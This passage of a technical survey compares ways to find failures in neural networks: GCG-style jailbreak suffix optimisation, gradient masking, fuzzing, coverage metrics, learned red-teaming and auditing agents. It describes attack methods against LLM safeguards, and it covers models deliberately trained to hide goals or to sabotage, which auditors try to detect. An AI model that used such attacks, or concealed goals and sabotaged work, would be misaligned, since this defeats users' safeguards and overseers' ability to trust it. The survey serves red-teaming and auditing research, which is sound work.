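$$L = -\log p(\text{chosen opening} \mid \text{request and added tokens}),$$

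which takes a single run. The hope is that once a model has begun to comply, it will continue. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, because aiming only for an agreeable first word could make the model drop the request and agree to something harmless.

Small changes in the search can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests swaps across all positions. With the same number of evaluations per step, AutoPrompt got the model Vicuna to produce an exact target string in 25% of cases, and GCG did so in 88%.

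### What newer versions improved

Several variants change one part of the loop. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also varies where in the prompt the added tokens go. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) avoids the backward calculation by training a small predictor to estimate the gradient from the model's internal activations. An estimate is enough because GCG uses the gradient only to make its shortlists.

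*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 text optimizers on four open models, with the same limit on computation, and ranked them by the loss each one reached. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, where lower is better. MAC, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, averaged about 3.5, and PAL, which samples candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3. A version of PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient averaged about 5, which is clearly worse than PAL but statistically indistinguishable from GCG. So the gradient helps, but a large part of the progress in these attacks comes from trying many swaps and keeping the best.

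In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the attack algorithms. The agents started with more than 30 published methods and tested each new version automatically. After 82 versions, the loss was about a tenth of that reached by conventional tuning of the existing methods. Most of the gain came from combining and tuning known techniques. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as replacing some tokens at random after a run of steps without improvement.

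### Flat regions

The simplest reason gradient attacks miss failures is that the loss can be almost flat where the attack starts. This happens even in undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found that many ordinarily trained image classifiers are so confident that the loss and its gradient are almost zero. On one such network, PGD failed on 6.26% of the test images. When they aimed the loss at the second most likely class, which gave the attack a usable gradient, it failed on only 0.10%.

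A gradient attack can also miss failures where the slope is so gentle that the attack needs more steps than it is given. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. After five steps of PGD, its robust accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so it had only seemed more robust because the attack stopped too early.

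### Masked and misleading gradients

Designers of a defense sometimes remove the slope themselves, often without meaning to. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven worked by making gradients useless, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and the other partly.

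One of the seven defenses converts each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes nothing but occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced this conversion with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient. The designers' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50%, and the new one reduced it to 0%.

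Another defense randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random version of the image is a poor guide to the next. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random versions and reduced the accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Other defenses first pass the image through a long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes huge. The one defense that partly survived was of this type and kept 55% accuracy.

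Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is relying on misleading gradients. For example, one large step may work better than many small ones, or random sampling may find failures that the gradient attack missed. An attack is also faulty if it is allowed to change the image without limit and its success rate still doesn't reach 100%.

Even a correct gradient can mislead an attack, because it describes only the linear piece of the network that contains the current input. A step that switches some ReLUs on or off moves the input to another piece with different slopes. Lee and Chandrakasan found that a single large step switched 7.73% of the ReLUs in one network. Smaller steps reduce this problem, which is one reason PGD works better than a single large step.

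### Failures too narrow to steer towards

In the toy network, the gradient is correct and nobody has masked it, but it is zero except within 0.001 of 0.7. A random start therefore has a 0.2% chance of getting any signal. With a suitably small step size, PGD finds a failure from nearly all of those starts, so the chance that 1,000 restarts succeed is about

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 0.86.$$

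Testing 1,000 random inputs without the gradient would succeed about 63% of the time. The gradient at most doubles the target's width, from 0.001 to 0.002.

That is still a good chance, but it collapses if the failure is equally narrow in more dimensions. Suppose the input is ten numbers between 0 and 1, and

$$h(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - 1000\,\max_i |x_i - 0.7|\big).$$

Now there is a slope only where all ten numbers are within 0.001 of 0.7. A random start lands there with probability 0.002^10, or about 10^−27. An attacker who had made a billion restarts every second since the universe began would probably have found nothing. The warning signs wouldn't help either, because random sampling would also find nothing.

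A failure is hard to find when it is narrow in many directions at once and nothing around it slopes towards it. A large number of dimensions alone does not make it hard to find. If we change the 1000 in the formula to 1, the whole region slopes, and PGD can reach a failure from any starting point. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, yet Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient calculations are often enough to attack them. Zhou and colleagues' planted counterexamples show that training can produce failures that PGD misses, but not that ordinary training produces many of them.

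### Tokens are far apart

GCG's estimate is accurate for small moves, but swapping a token is a large one. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the estimate can favor a token simply because it is far away. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the loss falls fastest to the east. One token is 1 unit east of the current one, and another is 2 units east and 5 units north. The estimated drop in loss is twice as large for the second token, even though most of that move is north, which the estimate ignores. Computing the exact loss for shortlisted candidates removes bad guesses, but it can't recover a good token that the estimate left off the shortlist.

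*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* shows that continuous inputs are much easier to attack than text. Two text attacks that predate GCG could change 30 tokens, but made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. In a separate test, they also missed most of the working prompts that brute force had shown to exist. PGD on images fed to Mini GPT-4, which is built on Vicuna, succeeded every time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the image attack could make changes of almost any size.

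Discrete search also gets stuck more easily. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG to look for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Its success depended heavily on the starting text, and prompts optimized in parallel often ended with very different losses, whereas Mądry and colleagues got closely bunched results on images.

Gradient attacks on text work even less well when the strings must meet extra requirements. Jain and colleagues tried to make GCG's strings look like natural text to get them past a gibberish filter. As they gave this goal more weight, the attack soon worked no better than sending the request alone. They would expect an attack on images to meet both goals quickly.

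### When the loss is not the failure

A text attack can also make the model begin with the chosen opening and still miss the failure that matters, because the model may then refuse or write something useless. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* describes a few replies in which Vicuna produced the toxic phrase and immediately took it back.

The opposite error, missing a real failure, is harder to notice. A model might give a harmful answer that starts one way while the attack tries to force an opening that the model rarely uses. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this on Google's Gemma 3 by replacing the standard opening with a reply from a version of the same model that had already lost its safeguards. The attack strings' median score on new requests rose to more than 1.5 times its previous level. Changing the loss function made little difference.

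A lower loss on the training request doesn't always mean that an attack works better on new ones. In one of the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, the published methods got the loss on a single training request very close to zero, but worked less often on new requests than the agents' methods, which had stopped at a higher loss. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed opening with an objective that depends on the meaning of the replies the model tends to give. This method again needs a judge, which can make mistakes. Many failures, such as a subtle bug in a long program, also have no telltale opening to aim for.

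### How much have stronger attacks repaired?

Many of these misses came from flaws in particular attacks, which researchers have since corrected. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defenses they studied just by using a better gradient, and AutoAttack does not need to be tuned for each new model.

On ordinary image classifiers, PGD now misses failures near very few images, if any. In one undefended network that Lee and Chandrakasan tested, it found failures near all but 0.02% of the images, so those are the only ones it could have wrongly counted as safe. For some networks trained to be robust, researchers can compare attack results with proofs. Croce and Hein's attacks put the robust accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier at 93.96%, and a verifier had proved that the true figure was at least 93.32%. Lee and Chandrakasan tested a network whose exact robust accuracy, 52.40%, had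 been found by a solver. Plain PGD gave 54.96%, and their repaired version gave 54.09%.

These results are strong evidence that PGD is good at finding a small change that makes a classifier mislabel a given image, which is the task it was built for. In undefended classifiers, such changes exist near almost every image, so the results are much weaker evidence that PGD can find isolated failures like the toy network's.

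An adapted attack can find even that failure. It runs the toy network normally but calculates the gradient as if the outer ReLU always passed its input through. This creates a slope towards 0.7 everywhere, so PGD with shrinking steps finds the failure from any starting point. This also works on the ten-dimensional version.

But it depends on how the network is built. The following network gives exactly the same output as the toy network for every input:

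$$h(x) = 0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000(x - 0.699)) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000(x - 0.7)) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1000(x - 0.701))$$

If we calculate the gradient as if all three ReLUs passed their inputs through, the slopes are −1000, 2000 and −1000, which add up to zero everywhere. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve would restore a slope towards 0.7 if the curve bends gradually enough for the slope to reach the starting point. The attacker has to choose that curve without knowing where the failure is or how narrow it is.

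## What does fuzzing find that gradients do not?

Fuzzing only requires running the system, not computing gradients, so it works on anything that accepts inputs and returns outputs. This includes systems that are hard to differentiate, such as a neural network connected to a flight simulator.

### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer starts with a pool of valid inputs, called seeds, and repeats five steps:

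1. Choose an input from the pool.
2. Mutate it, for example by adding noise to an image or replacing a character in a text.
3. Run the system on the mutated input.
4. Test whether the output is wrong. If it is, save the input as a failure.
5. Check whether the run did anything new. If it did, add the input to the pool.

Without the last step, this would be random testing. Suppose a program compares its input with the word "bird" one letter at a time and crashes if all four letters match. A random four-letter string has a 1 in 26^4 (456,976) chance of matching. A fuzzer that starts from "aaaa" and replaces one random letter has a 1 in 104 chance of putting a "b" in first place (one position in four, one letter in 26). When that happens, the program moves on to its second comparison, which no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer keeps "baaa". If it always mutates the newest input in the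 pool, it needs about 4 × 104 = 416 attempts on average to reach "bird".

For ordinary software, a fuzzer usually counts an input as new if it runs code that no earlier input ran. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *TensorFuzz* that this rule is of little use for neural networks, which often run the same code whatever the input. Their fuzzer instead records the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output. It keeps an input if its activations are more than a set distance from the closest ones recorded in earlier runs.

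One experiment used a digit classifier trained with a deliberately careless formula that could return "not a number", the value computers use when a calculation has no valid result. No image in the dataset triggered the error. In each of ten runs, the fuzzer found an input that did, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

The fuzzer found this error without anyone having to guess its cause. Odena and Goodfellow doubted that a gradient attack would help here, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary output is to "not a number". That is true if the tester doesn't know the cause. But formulas like this one often fail by taking the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero, and a tester who suspects this can use gradients to push the probability down.

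But keeping inputs that trigger new behavior helps only if some of them lie on the way to a failure. In the toy network, the outer ReLU is off unless x is within 0.001 of 0.7. If a mutation lands in that range, at 0.6992 for example, the fuzzer keeps it, and a few more small mutations will reach a failure. Until then, nothing guides the search. Like the gradient, the ReLU turning on at most doubles the width of the target.

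### How can a fuzzer tell that an output is wrong?

A crash is easy to recognize, but a mutated input usually comes without a correct answer to compare the output with. Testers usually work around this in two ways.

One method is to run several models on the same input and look for disagreements. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this approach for neural networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that its search changes an input so that the networks disagree and new neurons activate, within limits that the user sets to keep the input realistic. Odena and Goodfellow compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a 16-bit copy. The two agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then made limited changes to the images and found disagreements for about 70% of those it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found no new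 disagreements.

If a question has only one right answer and two models give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. But both can give the same wrong answer, which is more likely if they were trained on similar data. Comparing models is less useful for chatbots, since two different replies to a request may both be fine.

The other way is to make a harmless change to the input and check that the output stays the same. DeepTest, a tool for testing self-driving software, makes changes such as blurring or shearing a picture of the road, which should barely affect the steering angle. But the change may not be harmless. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the right answer, so a network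 could fail these tests without making a mistake.

### Does raising neuron coverage find more failures?

*DeepXplore* also introduced neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one input in a test set T activates above a threshold t:

$$\text{coverage}(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

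The idea of neuron coverage comes from software testing, where a test set cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. On three digit classifiers, the standard 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons, which suggests a lot of each network went untested. But the figure depends heavily on the activation threshold for counting a neuron as covered. In one small network that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, coverage was 96% with a threshold of 0 and 4% with a threshold of 0.75.

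Full coverage is also weak evidence that a network is safe. With a threshold of 0, the inputs 0.6992 and 0.9 together activate all three of the toy network's ReLUs, and the network is safe on both. The rewritten version at the end of the last section, which gives the same output as the original for every input, reaches full coverage on 0.9 alone. Low coverage can be more informative. If the original network's outer ReLU is still off after hundreds of tests, the tester knows that some of the network's behavior is untested.

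Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether raising coverage finds more or better failures. They gave PGD and another gradient attack a second goal of spreading activations evenly within a layer, which turns on neurons that would otherwise stay off. By varying the weight of this goal and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. For each combination of network, attack and threshold, they then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images the network got wrong.

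Only two of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The attacks succeeded on 65% of images on average without the extra goal, and on 35% when it had the most weight. With higher coverage, the images tended to look less natural, and the wrong answers could become less varied. In one set of digits, 45% of the network's answers were "8" after the attack, apparently because pictures of eights activate more neurons to begin with.

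Some loss of success is expected because the same small change to the image has to serve both goals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that coverage itself does harm, and Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation. But they also found no strong link between coverage and failures in DeepXplore's and DeepTest's test sets.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage looked useful in earlier work because of the search for adversarial inputs that went on at the same time. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer, was less effective than PGD. For small changes to images, fuzzing has no clear advantage over gradients.

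### What has replaced neuron coverage?

Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023 as a better measure, is based on how much the neurons in each layer vary and how much they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that it can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes all the original tests. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any input that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, which changed it by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. They accept that NLC could still guide a fuzzer, but it has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

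Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, kept ordinary neuron coverage and made the fuzzing loop faster. Their fuzzer runs on a graphics processor and handles up to 199 properties of a network at once. An input gets 10 points for activating a new neuron and 100 for violating a property, and inputs with more points are more likely to be mutated again. The fuzzer also scales the size of each mutation to the width of the input region.

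On two of the three benchmarks, this fuzzer tested about 34 to 40 times as many inputs per second as a version that handled one input at a time. On traffic-sign classifiers, the faster version found about 75,000 failing inputs and the slower one about 19,000. Both activated every neuron, so coverage can't explain the difference. The counts exaggerate the variety of the failures, however, because the fuzzer more often mutates inputs that have already failed, so many of the 75,000 may be near-copies. About half of its mutations are gradient steps, which makes it partly a gradient attack. Zhang and Sui haven't yet applied it to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

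Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on transformers ranging from BERT to a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. After they added noise to texts, the texts that the models now got wrong added only 0.32% more coverage than those the models still got right, so coverage rose mostly because the texts were new. Using coverage to choose mutations increased the number of adversarial inputs by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction. Either gain is small for the extra computation. The measures did better at ranking test sets by variety, which worked in 26 of 33 configurations.

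### Systems with a simulator in the loop

Fuzzing and other gradient-free searches are more useful when the network is only one part of a system. For example, when a network controls a simulated car, its output changes the car's speed, the new speed becomes its next input, and a failure may appear many seconds later. If the simulator is a closed program or makes sudden switches such as gear changes, there may be no usable gradient from the failure back to the original input. There may also be none when an AI agent runs code or calls outside tools.

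The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, measures how well these searches work. Each tool gets ten trials to violate a requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Most tools score how close each run came to a violation. If the requirement is that a car's speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds, the score is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. The tools can compare scores between runs without calculating a derivative.

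Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, give results for exactly this requirement, on a model of an automatic transmission. The inputs are the throttle and the brake, which can change at most every five seconds:

| Method | How it chooses the next input | Trials that found a violation | Mean simulations in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | At random | 0 of 10 | – |
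| ATheNA | Optimizes the score together with a hint from an engineer | 0 of 10 | – |
| ForeSee | Combines a tree search with hill climbing | 8 of 10 | 472.6 |
| CRLFal | Trains a controller by reinforcement learning to cause a violation | 10 of 10 | 30.7 |
| GLLMPro | Asks the language model GPT-5 for suggestions | 10 of 10 | 1 |

Random inputs violated the transmission's other nine requirements in every trial, so most of these failures weren't rare. This failure was rare because it probably requires high throttle and little braking throughout, which random inputs seldom provide. ATheNA had a hint that directed it toward such inputs and still failed. GPT-5 succeeded on its first attempt every time. It received the requirement and the signal names, so it could work out that holding down the accelerator makes a car go fast. It may also have learned about this public benchmark in training. Its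 advantage could disappear on a requirement with less descriptive signal names or a less obvious failure.

The competition also includes a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. None of the tools that tried it found a violation, but this is only weak evidence that the controller is safe. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018), which introduced the benchmark, found violations with a gradient-based search in cases where black-box methods failed. Its score is not differentiable, because it takes maximums and minimums over the whole run. The method therefore finds the moment when the run came closest to a violation and uses gradients to push the system further toward one at that moment. It doesn't need the simulator's code, but it does need the simulator to supply linear approximations of the system's behavior,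 and it works only for networks with smooth activation functions. Gradients can therefore sometimes be used even when the network runs in a control loop or the property's score is not differentiable.

### Prompt fuzzers

A prompt fuzzer applies the same loop to a language model. It starts with a set of prompts, changes them, sends them to the model and passes the replies to a judge. The changes range from swapping characters to paraphrasing, translating or combining prompts. If the model is available only through a text interface, the fuzzer can't read its activations, so it has to use the replies alone to decide which prompts to keep.

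Odena and Goodfellow built an early fuzzer for a small network they had trained on Shakespeare to predict text one character at a time. The fuzzer deleted, added or replaced characters in the opening text, and kept openings that put the network in a new internal state. They fixed the random numbers used for sampling, so the same opening always produced the same continuation. In 24 hours, the fuzzer got the network to write six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to write one. They ran each method only once, so the size of the gap may be partly luck.

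Which prompts a fuzzer is likely to find depends on its seeds and mutation rules. For a 100-character prompt with 95 possible characters, replacing one character gives 100 × 94 = 9,400 different prompts, and replacing five gives about 5.5 × 10^17. A fuzzer that only replaces characters can in principle reach every prompt of that length, but in practice it stays close to its seeds unless it has a good basis for keeping the intermediate prompts. It would almost never produce a French translation of the prompt, which a fuzzer with a translation rule could produce in one step. The translation rule would not help find a failure that depends on an unusual string of punctuation.

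If every seed prompt is about chemistry and no mutation rule changes the subject, the fuzzer will never test the model's financial advice. A fuzzer that only mutates single prompts will miss failures that appear after a long conversation. A language model that rewrites the prompts can change the subject, language and style at once, but then the search depends on what that model tends to write.

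## How does learned red-teaming search, and where does it not look?

A prompt fuzzer that uses a language model to rewrite its prompts is close to learned red-teaming, but in learned red-teaming the attacking model also responds to the results. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge program scores how badly the reply fails. The attacker then receives the score, either as text it can read before its next attempt or as a reward that changes its weights.

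Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, ran this loop on a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The attacker was Gopher too, and the judge was a smaller version that they had trained to recognize offensive replies. They tried four ways of producing questions:

1. They prompted the attacker to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies.
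2. They put five of those questions into the prompt as examples, and strongly favored the ones that had worked. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1.
3. They trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions.
4. They used reinforcement learning, in which the attacker keeps writing questions and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

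The second and third methods drew offensive replies more often than the first. Reinforcement learning did best, with a success rate of over 40%.

Testers can redirect this kind of search by rewording the attacker's instructions. Using different prompts, Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot gave out real hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. The search also found different kinds of failures than human testers did. Only 2.3% of the first method's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% in a set written by paid human attackers, so a larger share of the failures it found came from innocent questions.

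### Why the attacker repeats itself

The 40% success rate is a poor guide to how many different failures the attacker found, because 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had learned that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, and thousands of such questions reveal little more than one failure. Researchers call this repetition mode collapse.

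The training objective explains much of this. In the form that Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give, leaving out the attacker's own instructions, it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π is the attacker, p is the target and R(y) is the judge's score for the reply y. The second term penalizes the attacker for moving away from π_ref, the ordinary language model it started as. Without it, the attacker could drift into gibberish that happens to score well. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

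This problem has an exact solution. If R̄(x) is the average score of the replies to prompt x, the best attacker writes x with probability

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\, e^{\bar{R}(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model writes two kinds of question equally often, and their average scores are 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.01, the best attacker writes the first kind e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the second, although both work well. With β = 1, it writes them almost equally often, but it has barely learned to attack, because it favors a question that scores 0.9 over one that scores 0 by a factor of only 2.5. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied β, with a stronger penalty making the prompts more varied but less effective.

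In practice, training makes the problem worse because the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried. Once one pattern works, the attacker uses it more often, collects more reward for it, and has fewer attempts left for anything else. Hong and colleagues point out that the objective does not reward novelty.

### Rewarding variety

Their remedy was to add such a reward. One version compares each prompt with all the earlier ones:

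$$B(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \text{earlier prompts}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

Here φ turns a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine is 1 for identical prompts and near 0 for unrelated ones. If the attacker has written the same prompt 100 times, those copies lower the next copy's bonus by 100 but barely change the bonus for an unrelated prompt. A second bonus penalizes repeated wording.

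Hong and colleagues also rewarded randomness, but that helped much less by itself. An attacker can pick at random from ten fixed prompts without ever finding a new one. With all the bonuses, their attacker's prompts were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and at least as effective. They were more effective on two chatbots trained to follow instructions, presumably because an attacker that keeps exploring is more likely to find better prompts.

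Quality-diversity search gets variety from how it stores its results. The designer divides prompts into cells, for example by topic and style, and the search keeps only the best prompt it has found for each cell. It creates new prompts by varying the stored ones. With ten topics and ten styles, even a very effective prompt can fill only one of the 100 cells. But the search doesn't reward variety in anything other than topic and style.

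### Investigators that start from a description

The attackers described so far search for any reply that a fixed judge scores as bad. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers that take a particular behavior as input and write prompts to elicit it. Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, but it can then handle new behaviors without searching from scratch for each one.

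They began with the case where the desired reply is an exact text. Finding a prompt that produces a given reply is hard, but running the target on a given prompt is easy. So they ran it on ordinary prompts, a million in one experiment, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its reply. They then had the investigator write several prompts for each desired reply and trained it to prefer the ones that made the target most likely to give that reply.

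Some investigators then collapsed onto telling the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues responded with further rounds of training, in which the reward for a prompt x and a desired reply y was

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y).$$

The second term is large and negative for any prompt that earlier investigators were likely to write, so asking for repetition no longer scored well. Later investigators found other strategies, such as opening with a heading or summary that leads into the reply.

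For behaviors described in words, one model writes replies that fit the description, and the investigator looks for prompts that produce them. With 25 attempts at each behavior, the combined investigators got a small Llama model to endorse 85% of a set of common misconceptions and to show 81% of a set of behaviors from a psychiatric manual. Investigators trained only to guess prompts from replies reached 82% and 76%, so the later training added little to these success rates.

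Learning is much harder when the behavior is very rare. If a failure appears in one reply out of a million, nearly every prompt gets the same score of zero, and the attacker has nothing to learn from. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on work by the research lab Transluce, describes a remedy, which the lab calls the propensity bound. The idea is to take replies from a second model, the proposal q, that shows the behavior more readily than the target p. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) writes the reward for a prompt x as

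$$\lambda S(x, y) + \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)},$$

where y is a reply drawn from the proposal and S measures how clearly it shows the behavior.

Suppose λ = 20, log q = −10, and the reply shows the behavior fully, so S = 1. If log p is −40 with one prompt and −25 with another, their rewards are −10 and 5. Even with the better prompt, the target would write that exact reply only about once in 72 billion tries. Sampling from the target would probably have scored both prompts zero, but with these rewards the attacker can tell which prompt is closer to eliciting the behavior. However, the method needs access to the target's probabilities and a proposal that can already produce the behavior.

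In more recent work from Transluce, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open-weight models, using automated searches. One search method used the models' internals to evolve prompts towards a behavior, and another wrote and tested prompts in bulk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Another model, Inkling, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked about cleaning grout. Some behaviors appeared in only 1% of replies to the prompt that triggered them, while others appeared consistently.

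The prompts in these examples look like ones an ordinary user might send. To make this more likely, *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of query that lead to failures, instead of single prompts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a way to predict how often rare failures will turn up in use by extrapolating from a limited set of test queries.

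### How often do auditing agents find what is there?

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a target model over many steps. It chooses its own questions, follows up on odd answers and reports suspected problems. Researchers measure how well this works by training a bad behavior into a model and checking whether the agent finds it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, used a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors that it doesn't admit to when asked, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) hid three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work among two harmless ones.

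| Test | Agent alone | With more help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one secret goal | Found it in 13% of runs | 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 14 behaviors | Found them in 35.5% of runs | 58.0% with the best extra tool |
| Treutlein and colleagues, three saboteurs | Exposed one | All three, when a human read the most suspicious transcripts |

The AuditBench rates come from lenient scoring, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. They also combine easy and hard cases. The agent reliably found flattery, which shows up in ordinary conversation. The average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behavior from example conversations before further training penalized them for confessing it. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models,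 and a stronger model might do better.

In many of the misses, the evidence was already available. One AuditBench model became peppier as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier test conversations described this directly, but agents that read them mistook it for sycophancy. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for making the target continue raw text, the agent never used it. The 58.0% in the table comes from a version that automatically generated many inputs for this tool.

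In the sabotage test, Treutlein and colleagues' agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. It almost always flagged sabotage correctly when scoring individual transcripts. But all five models misbehaved in various ways, and averaging the scores hid the clear cases of sabotage by two of the saboteurs, which the agent left out of its final report. The human auditor found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. For rare failures, those transcripts are usually more informative than the average score.

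Anthropic's other agents had narrower tasks. One held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviors, though a human had to review many of its transcripts. Another built tests for behaviors a researcher described, and 88% of those tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it.

### The Go programs

The best evidence that a trained attacker can find a failure nobody was looking for comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary learned to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround and capture the group while KataGo misjudged it as safe.

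KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and searching longer normally makes it stronger. The adversary could beat it even when KataGo searched up to ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the strategy and beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. The weakness is therefore general, and exploiting it doesn't require one exact sequence of moves. KataGo evidently hadn't learned to handle these positions by playing against itself, presumably because they seldom came up.

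KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an earlier adversary, trained further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, still won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. The developer then added positions from the new attacks too, but another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps per move. These rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the training helped. But it didn't remove the flaw, even though humans find the positions easy to play correctly.

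Go is an unusually good setting for this kind of search, with two advantages that chatbots lack. The rules determine who won, so the judge never makes a mistake. Any win also counted as a success, so the researchers didn't have to suspect a problem with rings of stones in advance.

### Failures that nobody described

Before a search for failures in a language model starts, someone usually has to say what counts as a failure. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates scenarios and measures how often a behavior appears in them, but a researcher has to specify the behavior. Telling the attacker to look for anything worrying removes this requirement, but the attacker still needs a reason to try a situation where the failure occurs.

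One of the AuditBench behaviors was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary conversation because nothing prompted it to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When a tool made the target model write the user's side of the conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs. A deliberately implanted trigger can be much harder to guess than a user's employer.

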